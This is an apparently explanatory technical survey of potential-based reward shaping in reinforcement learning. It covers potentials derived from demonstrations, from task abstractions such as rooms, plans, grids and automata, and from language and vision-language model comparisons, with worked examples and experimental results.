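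The second model is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces fake states and actions and a discriminator learns to score the real ones higher. The potential is the discriminator's score multiplied by c. This model gives no exact density, but it should scale better to images.

Wu and colleagues tested both potentials on two simulated tasks, inserting a peg into a hole and moving an object to a target. The demonstrations were near-optimal, and the base reward was −1 until success and 0 afterwards. The base algorithm, TD3, never found the goal by itself, and pure imitation succeeded only from some starting positions. Agents converged to the optimal policy in all five runs with the normalizing-flow potential and in four of five with the discriminator potential. On a real arm, with a fixed starting position and an intermediate reward for holding the peg above the hole, the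 agent with the discriminator potential learned a good policy after about 200 episodes. Its performance then dipped as it tried a straighter path and hit the holder. TD3 without shaping did not find the hole.

Wu and colleagues warn that a model peaked too sharply around the data can trap the policy in a local optimum. The designer therefore has to tune the density's smoothness, much as they have to choose σ for the similarity potential.

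### Distance to the next demonstrated state

A video shows positions but not the forces that produced them, so a potential built from video has to use states alone. *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) builds its potential from one such recording. At each time step, the agent receives the demonstrator's next state as a target g. The potential is minus the distance from the agent's state to g. Because the agent observes g, this is an ordinary potential over a state enlarged to include g.

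Suppose the demonstrator walks right along the bottom row of a grid, and the agent starts in the corner (0, 0) with the target at (1, 0). The potential is the negative of the agent's distance to the target in grid steps, so it starts at −1. Take γ = 1. If the agent moves right, the target advances to (2, 0), the potential stays at −1, and the shaping reward is 0. If it stays put, it is 2 steps from the new target and receives −1. If it moves up, it is 3 steps away and receives −2. The agent loses reward whenever it falls behind or leaves the demonstrated path, even for a route that is just as short.

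D-Shape also replays the agent's steps with different targets, taken from consecutive states that the agent reached, and recomputes the shaping reward for those targets. The agent thus gets practice at reaching targets even when it misses all the demonstrated ones.

The experiments used empty grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 squares, a fixed start in one corner and a goal in the opposite corner. With an optimal demonstration, D-Shape learned faster than four other methods, including Q-learning and a state-only version of the similarity potential. Most of the gain came from the shaping and the rest from the replayed targets. An agent that saw the targets but had neither shaping nor replay did no better than plain Q-learning.

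In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) trained an agent to control the muscles of a simulated two-legged runner. The base reward is the distance covered minus muscle strain. They marked the positions of the knees and feet in videos of a running cartoon figure, a computer-game character and a human. To calculate the potential, they took the inverse of the distance between each body part's position on the runner and its position in the video, then added up the results.

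Of the three videos and three distance formulas compared, the human video and a formula based on straight-line distance worked best, so both were kept. After 12 hours of training, the shaped agent ran twice as fast as a strong baseline assembled from the best entries in a 2017 competition. It still had a clear lead after 24 hours, even though the simulated runner has no arms and the human in the video used his. However, the inverse distance is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 100 at 0.01, so a tiny movement near a recorded position can outweigh a large improvement elsewhere.

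### A formula found from five demonstrations

A potential that depends on the details of a camera image may stop working when the camera or the object moves. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FLORA, a system that searches for a formula based on the relative positions of objects. Vision software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions. The potential is a short program that uses these positions to compute a progress score and identify the current stage of the task.

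The search has two levels. In the outer loop, a large language model writes several candidate programs, each with its own logic and adjustable numbers such as thresholds and weights. In the inner loop, Bayesian optimization tunes each program's numbers, using the results of earlier trials to choose which values to try next. The language model is then given the best programs, their scores and plots of their potentials, and writes improved versions.

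A program scores well if its stages match the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assigned to the recordings, its potential rises over time, and its shaping reward is rarely negative along a demonstration. The last criterion excludes potentials that rise so slowly that discounting turns progress into a penalty. Tuning uses three of the five demonstrations, and the other two help choose among programs. The search requires no trial and error on the robot, but it takes one to eight hours per task.

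Xu and colleagues also make the potential depend on earlier progress in the episode. Suppose lifting an object raises Φ from 0.1 to 0.8, and then the robot drops it and Φ returns to 0.1. Apart from discounting, the total shaping reward is the same as if the robot had never touched the object. They therefore divide the range of Φ into equal levels and let m be the highest level reached so far. Reaching each new level adds a bonus, and the sum of these bonuses, Ψ(m), acts as a second potential. With four levels and a bonus of 0.2 for each, the lift reaches the third level, so the combined potential after the drop is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 instead of 0.1.

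The optimal policies stay the same because Φ + Ψ is an ordinary potential once m is part of the state. In tasks that end, this guarantee also requires the combined potential, including the bonuses, to be zero at the end. The memory can therefore change the timing of the agent's credit for the lift, but if the attempt fails, the agent loses that credit when the episode ends. In two simulated manipulation tasks, adding the memory stabilized training, which was unstable with the plain potential.

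The main simulations used eight robot-arm tasks, with five scripted demonstrations each. Agents trained with FLORA succeeded 96% of the time on the four simple tasks and 42% on the four difficult ones, nearly double the rate with the best competing reward model. On a real arm, agents trained with FLORA for 20 minutes succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg. Those trained with ReWiND, a reward model that had also learned from large robot datasets, succeeded in 8 and 5 attempts respectively, but caught up by 40 minutes. Only agents trained with FLORA managed to unscrew a light bulb, succeeding in 9 of 20 attempts after an hour. The agents also started with demonstrations to learn from directly, 20 of them for the bulb, so training sometimes used more than five in total.

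### Do poor demonstrations limit the final policy?

Poor demonstrations can limit an agent's final performance if training stops before the agent reaches an optimal policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can delay reaching one arbitrarily. A shaped agent can therefore end training with worse performance than an unshaped one. The usual argument for these methods, that poor demonstrations may slow learning but cannot limit final performance, holds only for agents that reach an optimal policy.

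Several experiments support the argument. Brys and colleagues used four Mario demonstrators: a weak agent (962 points), a program that always moved right (1,250), a human (1,924) and a near-optimal agent (2,619). After 1,000 episodes, the shaped agents were as good as those trained with the other methods, whichever demonstrator they had. Wang and colleagues gave D-Shape recordings that ended between 2 and 12 squares from the true goal, and it still converged to the optimal return. When they added the distance to the demonstrator directly to the reward with a large weight, the agent moved away from the optimum.

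Wu and colleagues designed a harder test, in which the recordings lifted the peg unnecessarily high and contained wrong actions at places the best path has to cross. Agents with either potential still found the optimal policy. Agents that were instead penalized for deviating from the recorded actions succeeded or failed depending on the weight of the penalty.

The running experiment is weaker evidence. Malysheva and colleagues built a potential from a recording of a slow runner, their own baseline agent after 12 hours of training. After 20 hours, the shaped agent ran more than twice as fast as that runner, but an unshaped agent trained for 20 hours might have outrun it too. At 12 hours, the shaped agent was only about level with the baseline, so the recording had done little harm by then, with no sign that it had helped.

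Two results count against the argument, at least within the training time available. In the pole-balancing task, the longest recordings contained 4,096 steps, including many random moves by the demonstrator. After 1,000 episodes, agents with the similarity potential did worse than both HAT and the decision tree acting alone. The potential encouraged agents to copy each random move, whereas the tree smoothed these moves out.

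The other result is from the Mario comparison by Suay and colleagues, where agents with the similarity potential scored 1,268 after 20,000 episodes, close to the demonstrator's 1,224, while plain Q-learning reached 1,410. Suay and colleagues call the difference significant, but their test gives p = 0.059. The tests are also hard to reconcile with the averages, since they give p = 0.72 for the much larger gap between Q-learning and HAT. In the maze, the similarity potential reduced total reward (p = 0.02) but not final performance.

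The argument therefore holds in small tasks where training continues until the agent finds an optimal policy. In Mario, 20,000 episodes were too few to tell whether an agent was learning slowly or had stopped improving. The difference hardly matters to a designer who can't train for longer than that.

### Where the recordings mislead

A recording contains little information about places the demonstrator never visited. FLORA's formulas are meant to extend beyond the recordings, but they still need varied data. Xu and colleagues tested how well the potential ranked successful, partly successful and random attempts in a lever-pulling task, where a perfect score was 1. When objects were in new positions, the score was 0.92 with the usual demonstrations and 0.17 when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the range. The score was 0.93 when three of the five demonstrations were noisy and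 0.13 when all five were. They did not train agents with these degraded potentials, so the effect on learning is unknown.

Distance-based potentials extend further from the data, but the distance may not reflect the route the agent must take. In D-Shape's empty grids, the grid distance to the goal is exactly the length of the shortest route. If there were a wall, the nearest demonstrated state could be on the other side, and the agent would earn shaping reward for pressing against the wall. In the lava task of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the straight-line potential failed where the shortest-path potential succeeded. When γ is below 1, the small bonus that a negative potential gives on every step also grows with the distance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that at γ = 0.99, this bonus can total 3.24 times the largest potential difference from the goal over a 324-step episode. D-Shape avoided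 this because its experiments used γ = 1.

Another problem with similarity and density is that they measure what the demonstrator did, not how useful it was. Under the similarity potential, every recorded state and action scores 1. An agent that follows the recording exactly receives γ − 1 per step, which is −0.1 at γ = 0.9, so the shaping reward does not increase as the agent gets closer to the goal. The agent can still tell which way to go, because the recorded action scores higher than the others. A recording without actions doesn't provide this guidance, which may be why the state-only version did poorly against D-Shape. Pauses in the demonstration can do more harm with a density. If half of a recording shows Mario standing in front of a pipe, that position may get the highest potential in the level.

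Using the order of the states avoids this, but it assumes that later states are better. When Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's formula with a neural network trained on the same five demonstrations, the network's output had a correlation of 0.99 with time. Yet it scored only 0.60 at ranking good and bad attempts, against 0.80 for the formula. The network was trained only on successes, so it had little basis for recognizing failure. The formula also has trouble when the task requires a step back. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it partly out and try again at a different angle, and the potential penalizes this withdrawal even though it is the right move.

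## How is a potential built from a simplified version of the task?

A simplified version of the task can provide a potential even for states that no demonstrator visited, because every real state corresponds to some part of the simplified task. For example, a designer who cannot write down V* for a robot in a building may still know which rooms adjoin each other, and can use that to work out how many doors separate each room from the goal.

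To turn this knowledge into a potential, the designer chooses a map φ that assigns each state s to a group φ(s), such as the room the robot is in. The groups become the states of an abstract MDP, whose actions move from one group to another. The designer either writes down the abstract dynamics and rewards or has a program estimate them from experience. Value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly recomputes each state's value from those of its successors, then finds the optimal abstract values V̄*. Each real state takes the value of its group as its potential:

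Φ(s) = V̄*(φ(s)).

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that a robot following the abstract solution directly is likely to perform poorly, because the current group alone doesn't determine what happens next. If the abstract solution serves only as a potential, the robot can still correct the solution's errors.

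### Three rooms in a row

Suppose rooms A, B and C lie in a row, and C has a door to the goal. In the abstract MDP, moving to the next room takes one step, and reaching the goal earns 1. With γ = 0.9, the abstract values are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C.

Crossing from A to B then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and crossing from B to C also earns 0. A step that stays inside a room earns 0.9Φ − Φ = −0.1Φ, where Φ is the room's potential. Going back from B to A earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The agent therefore gets no positive shaping reward for making progress, and only avoids the penalty for staying in a room or going back. Inside a room, the shaping reward is the same in every direction, so it doesn't help the agent find the door.

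The signal is weak because the abstract MDP treats a whole room as one time step. If each room takes ten steps to cross, the true value on entering A is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, far below 0.81. The designer can correct this by discounting each abstract move by γᵏ, where k is the number of real steps it takes. In this example, the correction makes crossing into the next room clearly profitable:

| | One step per room | Ten steps per room |
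|---|---|---|
| Potentials of A, B and C | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.047, 0.135, 0.387 |
| Step inside A | −0.081 | −0.005 |
| A → B | 0 | +0.074 |
| B → C | 0 | +0.214 |
| B → A | −0.171 | −0.093 |

Rooms of unequal size cause a worse problem, because the shaping reward can then favor the slower route. Suppose room A has one door to a hall that takes 50 steps to cross and another to the first of two connected closets that take five steps each, and both routes end at the goal. If every room counts as one step, the hall has a potential of 1 and the first closet 0.9. The shaping reward is 0 for entering the hall and −0.09 for entering the closet, although the route through the closets is five times shorter. The optimal policy still uses the closets, but the agent has to discover this while the shaping reward favors the hall.

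### Plans and learned values

The designer can specify part of the abstract MDP and let an algorithm learn the rest. In *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, Marthi (2007) starts with a given grouping of states and set of abstract actions, such as "leave by the east door". The algorithm estimates from experience what each abstract action does, then solves the abstract MDP to obtain the shaped reward. Marthi reports significantly faster learning, but the grouping can still require expertise. For the board game Othello, it relied on knowing that corners and edges are good positions.

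Grześ and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the abstract MDP with a plan. The designer describes the abstract actions in STRIPS, a symbolic language for specifying what must be true before each action and what changes after it. A standard planner then finds a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, and a state's potential is its step number in that sequence.

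The test task is a maze of 13 by 18 cells with six flags. The agent earns a reward at the exit in proportion to the number of flags collected, so it can easily settle for leaving early with only a few. A simple potential that counts flags would encourage the agent to fetch the nearest one each time. The plan also includes the order in which the agent should visit the rooms. According to the paper's abstract, plan-based shaping outperformed both this simple potential and a basic version of Marthi's method.

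A plan covers only the abstract states along one route, so the designer has to choose potentials for all the others. If these are zero, an agent that leaves the plan at step 5 receives a shaping reward of −5. When the plan is wrong and its next step is impossible, this penalty may keep the agent stuck there forever. Grześ and Kudenko instead give an off-plan state the potential of the last plan step the agent reached. They store the highest such potential for each off-plan state so that it doesn't keep changing.

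The agent can also learn the abstract values while it learns the task, as Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, propose. The designer supplies only the grouping. Each time the agent moves from group z to group z′ after k real steps, it updates

V(z) ← V(z) + α( r + γᵏV(z′) − V(z) ),

where α is the learning rate and r is the discounted reward collected on the way. The factor γᵏ accounts for rooms of different sizes. There are far fewer groups than states, so information about the goal spreads through the abstract values sooner than through the agent's own table. The result is a dynamic potential that starts at zero and gives no guidance until the agent has found some reward.

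### Grids, subgoals and automata

If the designer has no natural way to group states, a program can divide the state space into equal cells. *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* (Burden and Kudenko, 2020) divides the mountain car's position and speed into 50 intervals each. The agent first explores without learning, favoring actions it has rarely tried, while the program records every move from one cell to another. Each recorded move becomes an abstract action that always succeeds, with a reward equal to the sum of the base rewards collected during the move. The designer marks the goal cells, and value iteration then computes the value of each cell, which is used as the potential.

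DQN is a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. In the mountain car and two other small control tasks, DQN learned significantly faster with the grid potential than without it, even counting the time spent exploring and solving the abstract MDP. Learning the cell values online instead helped only mildly in the other two tasks and slowed learning in the mountain car. A neural network generalizes from few visits, but each cell needs several before its value is accurate, so the potential improved more slowly than the agent it was meant to guide.

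In the two other tasks, every abstract move counts as 1 instead, so the potential measures the number of moves between cells, not time. Burden and Kudenko acknowledge that this may reward poor behaviour when the agent passes through some cells slowly, but their agents still improved. They also give the shaping reward only when the agent changes cells. This removes the penalty for steps inside a cell, but the potentials no longer cancel along a trajectory.

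Suppose the three rooms have potentials of −3, −2 and −1, each room takes ten steps to cross, and every step has a base reward of −1. With γ = 0.9, moving from A to B earns a shaping reward of 1.2 and moving back earns −0.7. Walking to the goal then has a return of −8.92, but walking to the first door and stepping back and forth through it forever has a return of −8.84, so finishing is no longer optimal. Burden and Kudenko used discount factors between 0.95 and 0.995, and at any of those values finishing would be much better than shuttling in this example.

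A grid also becomes impractical when a state consists of many numbers. Dividing each of 25 numbers into ten intervals gives 10²⁵ cells. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) avoids this by using an ordered list of subgoals supplied by people. The abstract state is the number of subgoals the agent has reached in the episode, so a list of two gives three abstract states. The agent learns their values with the online rule above.

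In a robot-arm task with 25 numbers per state, all five volunteers named the same two subgoals, reaching a position from which the arm could grasp the object and then grasping it. Agents shaped with these subgoals reached a 60% success rate about 30 training epochs sooner than agents without shaping. Their final rates were close, at 67% with shaping and 63% without. With randomly chosen subgoals, the final rate was 43%. Each result is an average of only five training runs.

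Ten other volunteers chose subgoals in two navigation tasks. In a small grid of four rooms, agents with these subgoals needed 33 episodes before they could reach the goal within 50 steps, compared with 36 for random subgoals and 52 without shaping. The random subgoals may have done nearly as well because about 65% of them lay on an optimal route. In the harder task, steering a ball around obstacles, only about 20% of random subgoals lay on an optimal route, and the volunteers' subgoals had a larger advantage.

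Okudo and Yamada also tried a simpler potential of 1 at each subgoal and 0 everywhere else, which was the slowest method in the four-room grid. Under this potential, an agent that reaches a subgoal loses the reward on the next step, whereas a potential that counts the subgoals reached doesn't drop when the agent moves on.

An automaton can track more complicated progress. It consists of a few states and rules for moving between them when certain events occur. Designers can write one by hand or generate it from a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "first fetch the key, then open the door". The key-and-door task needs the states "no key", "key" and "done". Treating each event as one abstract step gives these states potentials of 0.9, 1 and 0 with γ = 0.9, the same as for the last two rooms and the goal. The designer can also combine the automaton with a map, so that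 the potential depends on both the agent's room and its progress.

### A hierarchy of abstractions

A single abstraction has to be simple enough to solve but detailed enough to guide the agent. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, ease this conflict by using several levels of abstraction. For a robot, the bottom level might describe its exact position and speed, the middle level its cell on a grid, and the top level only its room. Training starts at the top, and the values from each level become the potential for the level below. The designer has to specify how states correspond between neighbouring levels, but not how actions do, so an action like "leave the room" doesn't have to be translated into motor commands.

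Shaping adds γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀) to the return of an n-step episode. Unusually, Cipollone and colleagues keep the final potential, Φ(xₙ), when an episode ends. Setting it to zero would preserve the optimal policies, but every failed episode from the same start would then have the same return, however close the agent came to the goal. In their method, with γ = 0.98 and a limit of 70 steps, an agent that runs out of time in room C earns 0.046 more than one that is still in room A.

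They call the resulting task the biased MDP, because its optimal policies can differ from those of the real task. Suppose an agent next to the goal has two options. The first reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the episode where the potential is 0. The second reaches the goal with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends the episode in room C, where the potential is 1. The first option is better in the real task. But if we leave out the starting potential, which is the same for both, and set γ = 0.9, the second earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94 in the biased MDP and the first earns only 0.5.

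To recover the right policy, Cipollone and colleagues train two learners on the same experience. The first chooses the actions and learns from the shaped reward. The second learns only from the base reward, and its policy is the final result. The second learner needs an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn the best policy while the agent follows a different one. They prove that the second learner converges to an optimal policy for any abstraction, provided the first keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover how long convergence takes.

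### Measuring the quality of an abstraction

A good abstraction should lead the agent to explore in useful places. Cipollone and colleagues therefore define its exploration loss as the most value, over all starting states, that an agent would lose in the real task by following an optimal policy of the biased MDP. Their bound covers tasks where the agent earns 1 on reaching a goal and 0 otherwise:

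loss ≤ 2N(ε + γν) / (1 − γ)².

N is the number of abstract states. ν measures how much the real values vary among the places where the agent can enter one group from another. If a single door connects two rooms, the agent always enters at the same place, so ν is 0. If there are two doors and the values just beyond them are 0.5 and 0.3, the best single estimate is 0.4, which is off by 0.1 for each door, so ν is 0.1. ε is the largest difference between the biased and the truly optimal policies in the probability of reaching a particular next group after a particular number of steps.

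The bound is not very useful for checking an abstraction in advance. With eight rooms and γ = 0.98, it equals 40,000 × (ε + 0.98ν), while the loss can never exceed 1. Calculating ε also requires the optimal policy, which the agent is still trying to find. The bound does explain why rooms with single doors suit the method, because ν is then 0.

### Experiments with rooms

Cipollone and colleagues tested the method on grids with four and eight rooms, where moves fail 4% of the time. The abstract MDP has one state per room. They used a discount factor of 0.98 for the grid but 0.9 for the abstract MDP, as if crossing a room took about five steps. With the values from the three-room example, these settings would make crossing from A to B worth 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.81 = +0.072 instead of 0.

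All the tested methods learned the four-room grid fairly easily. On the eight-room grid, plain Q-learning did not converge within 300,000 steps, while the two-learner method steadily reached the optimum. It also beat Delayed Q-learning, which is guaranteed to learn in polynomial time. These comparisons include the steps spent training the abstract level. Setting the terminal potential to zero noticeably slowed learning.

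They then added errors to the abstract map. One version had a direct passage to the goal that didn't exist in the grid, and another had a second false passage as well. Learning slowed as the errors increased, but the agents still found the right policy and did better than agents without an abstraction.

The last task combined three levels with an automaton. A robot with continuous position and speed had to visit the entrances of two rooms in order, enter each room if the door was open, and interact with anyone inside. Cipollone and colleagues report that the shaping helped a neural-network learner explore, even though it earned a reward only for completing the whole sequence. The learning curve for this task is for the learner trained on the shaped reward, while the convergence proof covers a different learner. The experiment therefore supports the abstraction as a guide but doesn't test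 whether the learner covered by the proof recovers the right policy in a large task.

### Is the second learner necessary?

Training two learners doubles the computation for updates. Canonaco and colleagues argue that one learner is enough for goal-reaching tasks. They prove that keeping the final potential doesn't change the ranking of policies that reach the goal within the time limit. When a policy reaches the goal sooner, both the goal reward and the goal's potential are discounted less.

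The proof assumes that the goal has the highest potential, but Cipollone and colleagues' definition gives the goal a value of 0. The conclusion still holds in the three-room example. Ignoring the starting potential, an agent that finishes in n steps earns γⁿ⁻¹, and one that runs out of time after H steps earns at most γᴴ, which is less. The result does not extend to policies that only sometimes reach the goal, as the choice between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 shows.

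For other tasks, they calculate how long episodes must be for the optimal policy to survive. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, potentials lie between 0 and Φmax, and the best policy is worth δ more than the second best. The time limit H must then satisfy

γᴴ < δ / ( Φmax + R/(1 − γ) ).

If γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, and R and Φmax are both 1, this requires 918 steps.

On the eight-room grid, a single Q-learner with shaping learned faster than the two-learner method. Canonaco and colleagues attribute this to the absence of bias in goal-reaching tasks. The two-learner method may also be slower because its second learner trains only on the sparse base reward.

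They also analyse why a good abstraction should reduce the experience needed. In value iteration, a potential that halves the initial error in the values saves about 69 rounds of updates at γ = 0.99. This saves computation rather than experience, since value iteration is given the dynamics. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly. To reduce noise, they often subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the state's value, from the measured returns. Canonaco and colleagues show that potential-based shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the baseline. A potential close to the true values should therefore make each update more precise and reduce the number of episodes needed.

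### Abstractions of Atari games

Canonaco and colleagues built abstractions of three Atari games by leaving out enemies, traffic or whole areas. Their agents used DQN with a simple network that reads the game's 128 bytes of memory. They compared these agents with one that used the same network without shaping and one that used a larger network to learn from screen images.

| Game | What the abstraction leaves out | Abstract states | Result with shaping |
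|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | The cars | 177 | Faster learning than without shaping, but a lower final score than the image network |
| Q\*Bert | The enemies | 1,172,830 | The image network's score with about a quarter of the experience |
| Venture | The monsters and everything inside the treasure rooms | 106,929 | The best score by a wide margin |

The gain was largest in Venture, where the agent has to complete a long sequence of actions before it receives any reward. In Freeway, rewards are much easier to reach, and a potential that ignores the cars helps little.

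Canonaco and colleagues changed the shaping formula wherever that made it practical or improved the scores, so these results don't test pure potential-based shaping. In Q\*Bert, the abstraction has the same discount factor as the game, so every optimal abstract move earns a shaping reward of 0, as in the three-room example. They replaced this 0 with a bonus of 0.1. In Venture, they multiplied the shaping reward by 1,000 and gave none when the agent stood still. They acknowledge that such changes may alter the optimal policy. In Q\*Bert, they also simplified the colours in the network's input, which improved the scores even without shaping.

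### When the abstraction leaves out too much

Every abstraction leaves something out, and if it leaves out an obstacle, the resulting potential can mislead the agent. Suppose the door between B and C is locked but the abstraction treats it as open, and the only route to the goal starts in A. An agent in B loses 0.09 for every step it stays there and 0.171 for going back to A, so going back is the right move but has the worst immediate reward. The agent has to go back despite this penalty before it can find the route to the goal.

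Experiments differ on how much such errors matter. Cipollone and colleagues' agents coped with two false passages. But Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, in *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*, write that ignoring all prior knowledge was sometimes better than using a partly wrong plan, so they revise the faulty knowledge. One likely reason for the difference is that an abstract MDP gives every room a value, while a plan describes only one route and gives no guidance once that route fails.

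Moving obstacles are harder to include in an abstraction. Canonaco and colleagues considered a second abstraction for the treasure rooms in Venture but could not leave out the monsters, because the best path to the treasure depends on where they are. A potential based on the shortest path would have misled the agent, so the researchers gave no shaping reward inside these rooms and left the agent to learn them from the game's score.

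An abstraction can also group states with very different prospects. If the goal is behind a locked door and states are grouped only by room, the agent has the same potential with or without the key. Picking up the key then earns no shaping reward, and the potential draws the agent to a door it can't open. In the mountain car task, a grid over position alone would give a stationary car and a fast one at the same spot the same potential.

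Adding the key or the speed to the abstract state solves the problem but makes the abstract MDP larger. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of groups, and Q\*Bert already needs more than a million to keep track of 21 tiles. The designer therefore has to understand the task well enough to decide which facts matter. To reduce this work, Canonaco and colleagues propose future research on learning abstractions from the agent's own experience and building them from images. FLORA's language model already makes a related decision when it chooses the stages into which each program divides the task.

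## How do language and vision-language models supply a potential?

Language models can help the designer decide which facts about a task matter. Their training text describes how people open locked doors, cook and fill in web forms, so the designer doesn't have to specify that the agent needs the key before it can open the door. To build a potential, the designer still needs a number for every state the agent visits, and can get it from a model in four ways.

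Suppose the task is to wash a cup. The designer can describe the current state to the model and ask for a score, say from 0 to 5. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes a potential built from scores for subgoals. The designer can also describe two states, such as the cup in the agent's hand and the cup on the shelf, and ask which is closer to the goal. Or the designer can ask for a program that computes progress from the cup's position. Finally, the designer can ask for a sequence of milestones, such as finding the cup, picking it up and reaching the sink, and then ask which one the agent has reached.

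| Request to the model | Calls to the model | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| A score for a state | One for every state | Scores too crude for complex tasks |
| The better of two states | Thousands of pairs, after which a small network does the scoring | A habit of picking the option in one position |
| A program that measures progress | One or a few, before training | Wrong formulas; no use without variables such as positions |
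| The milestone a state has reached | One to write the ladder, then one for every state | States on the wrong rung; no signal between rungs |

### Which judgements are reliable?

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared rewards built from a language model's scores, comparisons and programs. They also tested a method that turns the observation and a description of the goal into vectors and uses the similarity of the vectors as the score. The tests covered five web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated tabletop tasks. The agents trained on the model's reward without the base reward, so the results concern the quality of the model's judgements, not of the shaping.

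Only comparisons gave useful rewards in all four domains. Direct scores did almost as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind in NetHack. Vector similarity did worst overall.

How well programs written by language models worked depended on what else the designer could provide. On the robot-arm tasks, code that GPT-4o wrote for camera images led to 0% success without an expert demonstration in the prompt and 79% with one. When the code could use position data instead, success was 5% without background knowledge about the environment's functions and 76% with it. Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, reached only 10% with that knowledge. Comparisons by PaliGemma, a much smaller vision-language model, led to 72% success without any of these aids.

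Comparisons fail when the model can't interpret its observations. PaliGemma's comparisons led to only 15% success on a task where a robot arm sweeps a puck into a hole. Performance improved substantially after Klissarov and colleagues trained PaliGemma further on about 100 captioned images of the task. They also tested a version of Wordle with a different colour code, where the model's preferences were almost unrelated to the value of a position. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the relation.

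The models could often recognize progress in games they couldn't simulate. When asked to predict the next observation, they were right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. To build a potential, a designer only needs the model to recognize progress, which is easier than predicting observations.

One of their findings suggests that such judgements suit potentials better than rewards. The scores learned from comparisons correlated more strongly with the agent's value function late in training than early on. In Wordle, they correlated almost perfectly with the values of a near-optimal policy. Scores that resemble V* should make a good potential, but using them as the reward also gives the agent reward for staying where it is.

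Earlier work on NetHack had countered this by dividing the reward by the cube of the number of times the agent had seen the same observation in the episode, so a second visit earned an eighth as much. Klissarov and colleagues replaced the counts by showing the model pairs of sequences and asking it to avoid repetitive ones. This worked about as well when they kept collecting new preferences during training, but performance collapsed when they collected the preferences beforehand, probably because the improving agent reached situations that the earlier data didn't cover. A potential learned only from early data could become uninformative for the same reason.

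### From comparisons to a potential

To turn comparisons into numbers, researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each state a score r(s) and assumes that state a beats state b with probability

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / ( e^r(a) + e^r(b) ).

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, a wins with probability 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference between scores matters. A neural network learns the scores by making the recorded answers as probable as possible. Scattered wrong answers do limited damage because the scores have to fit all the comparisons together.

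*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses this model to build a potential from camera images. The system, VLM-PBRS, needs only the images and a one-sentence goal such as "Open a drawer." The agent itself learns from numerical data about the positions of the robot and the objects.

The agent explores without guidance for the first 10,000 steps while the system stores images. After that, the system draws 20 random pairs of stored images every 4,000 steps and sends each pair to a vision-language model. The prompt asks the model to describe what the images have in common and how they differ in relation to the goal. The model then answers 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference. A network learns Bradley-Terry scores from these answers, ignoring the −1s. The potential is

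Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^−r(s)),

except in terminal states, where it is 0. The fraction is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, in line with the limits on scale from Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper.

States with scores of 1 and 2 have potentials of 0.66 and 0.79. At γ = 0.99, moving from the lower to the higher gives a shaping reward of about 0.13, and moving back gives about −0.14. If the scores were 11 and 12 instead, both potentials would be almost 0.90, and the shaping reward for either move would be close to zero. The comparisons can't rule out these higher scores, because they don't determine the constant offset added to every score. In practice, a network's scores usually start near zero, where the sigmoid is steep.

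The learner is soft actor-critic, which trains repeatedly on steps stored in a replay buffer. The stored rewards include shaping from older potentials, so VLM-PBRS recomputes every shaping reward in the buffer after each update of the scores. Otherwise the learner would combine differences from many potentials, and those differences do not cancel along a trajectory. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 proof that policy invariance also holds for dynamic potentials.

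A run of a million steps needs about 5,000 comparisons. A poor potential should only slow learning, so the comparisons come from fairly small models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion, each of which runs on a single graphics card. In tests on four tasks, batches of 10, 20 and 40 comparisons worked about equally well, and only batches of 5 were clearly worse.

### How accurate are the comparisons?

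To measure accuracy, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from runs of expert policies and asked about all 10,000 ordered pairs. The correct answer was the image where the object was closer to its goal position or, if the object was in the same state in both, the image where the gripper was closer to the object. An image paired with itself has no correct answer, so a model that always picks the second image would be right 49.5% of the time.

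| Task | Model | Accuracy | Share of answers for the second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | Ovis2 | 59.4% | 81% |
| Window-open | Ovis2 | 54.7% | 94% |
| Drawer-open | Ovis2 | 47.7% | 93% |
| Door-open | Ovis2 | 48.5% | 89% |
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% | 40% |
| Top-burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 41% |
| Light-switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% | 56% |

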